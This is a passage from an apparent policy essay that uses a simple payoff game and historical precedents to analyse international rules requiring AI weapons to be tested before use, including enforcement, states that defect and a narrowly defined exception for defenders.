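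Buyers now tend to favor weapons labelled "combat-proven", but they could refuse any weapon that came without a complete record of its failures in combat. Britain and Australia have helped pay for the Precision Strike Missile, so they are in a position to ask for its record.

Rivals could threaten something more drastic. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. The penalty would be far above 1, but sabotaging a nuclear power's military computers could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

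Licences and lost sales could probably deter most companies from careless trials abroad. None of these measures alone seems enough to deter a great power that expects a real military advantage, and even all of them together might not be. States would be much more likely to keep a rule when early use gains them little, as in many trials in other countries' wars, than when it might decide a war of their own.

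### If only one side obeys

Opponents of such a rule can object that it would bind only scrupulous states. The game supports this objection. Suppose the rule lowers A's payoff for fielding early by 1.5 but doesn't change B's. A waits, B fields early, and A gets 1. Without the rule A would have got 2, so the rule has hurt A, which obeyed it, and helped B, which didn't.

Negotiators could make the rule take effect only once the main rivals had joined, but the 1996 nuclear test ban has a similar condition and still has not taken effect because some of the required states have not ratified it. They could also free each state from the rule if an enemy broke it, a right many governments reserved when they joined the Geneva Protocol on gas. This would be safer for states that follow the rule, but it would bring back the problem of proving a breach.

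The objection is much weaker when fielding a weapon early brings no real lead. In the game, an untested weapon is assumed to help its user, but a drone that attacks tractors wastes warheads and may turn local people against the army. A scrupulous state loses nothing by testing such a weapon first, whatever its rival does.

### If the new weapon would spare civilians

Delay can also kill civilians if the new weapon is more accurate than the old one. Suppose an army's artillery kills ten bystanders a month. A new drone would kill four a month if it works well and sixteen if it doesn't, and a month of tests would show which.

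| Chance that the drone works well | Deaths in a year if the army fields it now | Deaths in a year if the army tests it first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 87 |
| 95% | 55 | 57 |

With even odds, testing first saves 33 lives on average, because the army can keep its artillery if the drone turns out to be bad. If the army is already 95 per cent sure of the drone, waiting costs about two lives. The objection is therefore right when the evidence is already strong, but then the weapon should be close to meeting a sensible minimum standard. (The figures assume that an army using a bad drone would not notice for a year. If it would notice within weeks, early use looks better.)

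### Would an exception for defenders swallow the rule?

A state fighting for survival may be unwilling to wait even a month. In the game, a state that waits while its enemy fields early gets 1, but a country facing conquest might get −20. Fielding early would still bring it 2, so only a penalty above 22 would make waiting the better choice. No court or buyer can threaten a government with anything worse than conquest. Such a government also has little reason to value later rounds, since it may not survive to play them.

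A rule without an exception for defenders would fail the first time a state was invaded. But nearly every state at war says it is defending itself, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If that claim were enough to qualify, the exception would cover almost every war.

The exception could depend instead on facts that others can check. A state could use an insufficiently tested weapon against invading forces on its own internationally recognised territory, or let an ally do so there, if it had no proven weapon that could serve the same purpose. The damage the weapon could do would have to be tightly limited, and the army would have to record the weapon's failures. Permission would lapse after six months unless the government publicly renewed it. Germany's licence for Ukraine and the Gulf states also had an end date.

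Earlier cases suggest that these conditions would exclude many trials. Ukraine's interceptor drones and Patriot in Saudi Arabia in 1991 would qualify, but chlorine at Ypres and the missile at Lamerd would not. The herbicides in Vietnam are a harder case. The South Vietnamese government agreed to the spraying of its own territory, so they would fail only because nobody had shown a limit on the harm they could do. That condition therefore matters as much as the one about territory. The exception also would not cover an untested Ukrainian drone aimed at an airfield inside Russia, even if bombers were taking off from there to attack Kyiv. Ukraine would probably ignore the rule in that case, and many of its allies would sympathise.

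American drug law has a similar exception. In a declared emergency, the FDA may allow an unapproved drug if there is reason to believe it may work, its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. In March 2020 the FDA allowed hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients, and in June it withdrew the permission as evidence against the drug accumulated. An emergency exception can therefore end before the emergency does if someone other than the user has the power to end it.

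A general staff at war has no such regulator, but a defender usually depends on other countries for weapons, money or data. Those countries could make some of that help conditional on seeing the record of failures. A threat to cut off air defence would punish the people the exception is meant to protect, so withholding a contract for one badly tested drone would be more proportionate.

The exception is both hardest to refuse and most dangerous for weapons with no known limit on their damage. In 1996 the ICJ advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether that still held when a state's survival was at stake. Governments drafting a rule for AI weapons would have to answer that question. They have good reason to refuse the exception even to a state fighting for its survival, because a swarm or cyber agent that went wrong could kill people in countries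 outside the war.
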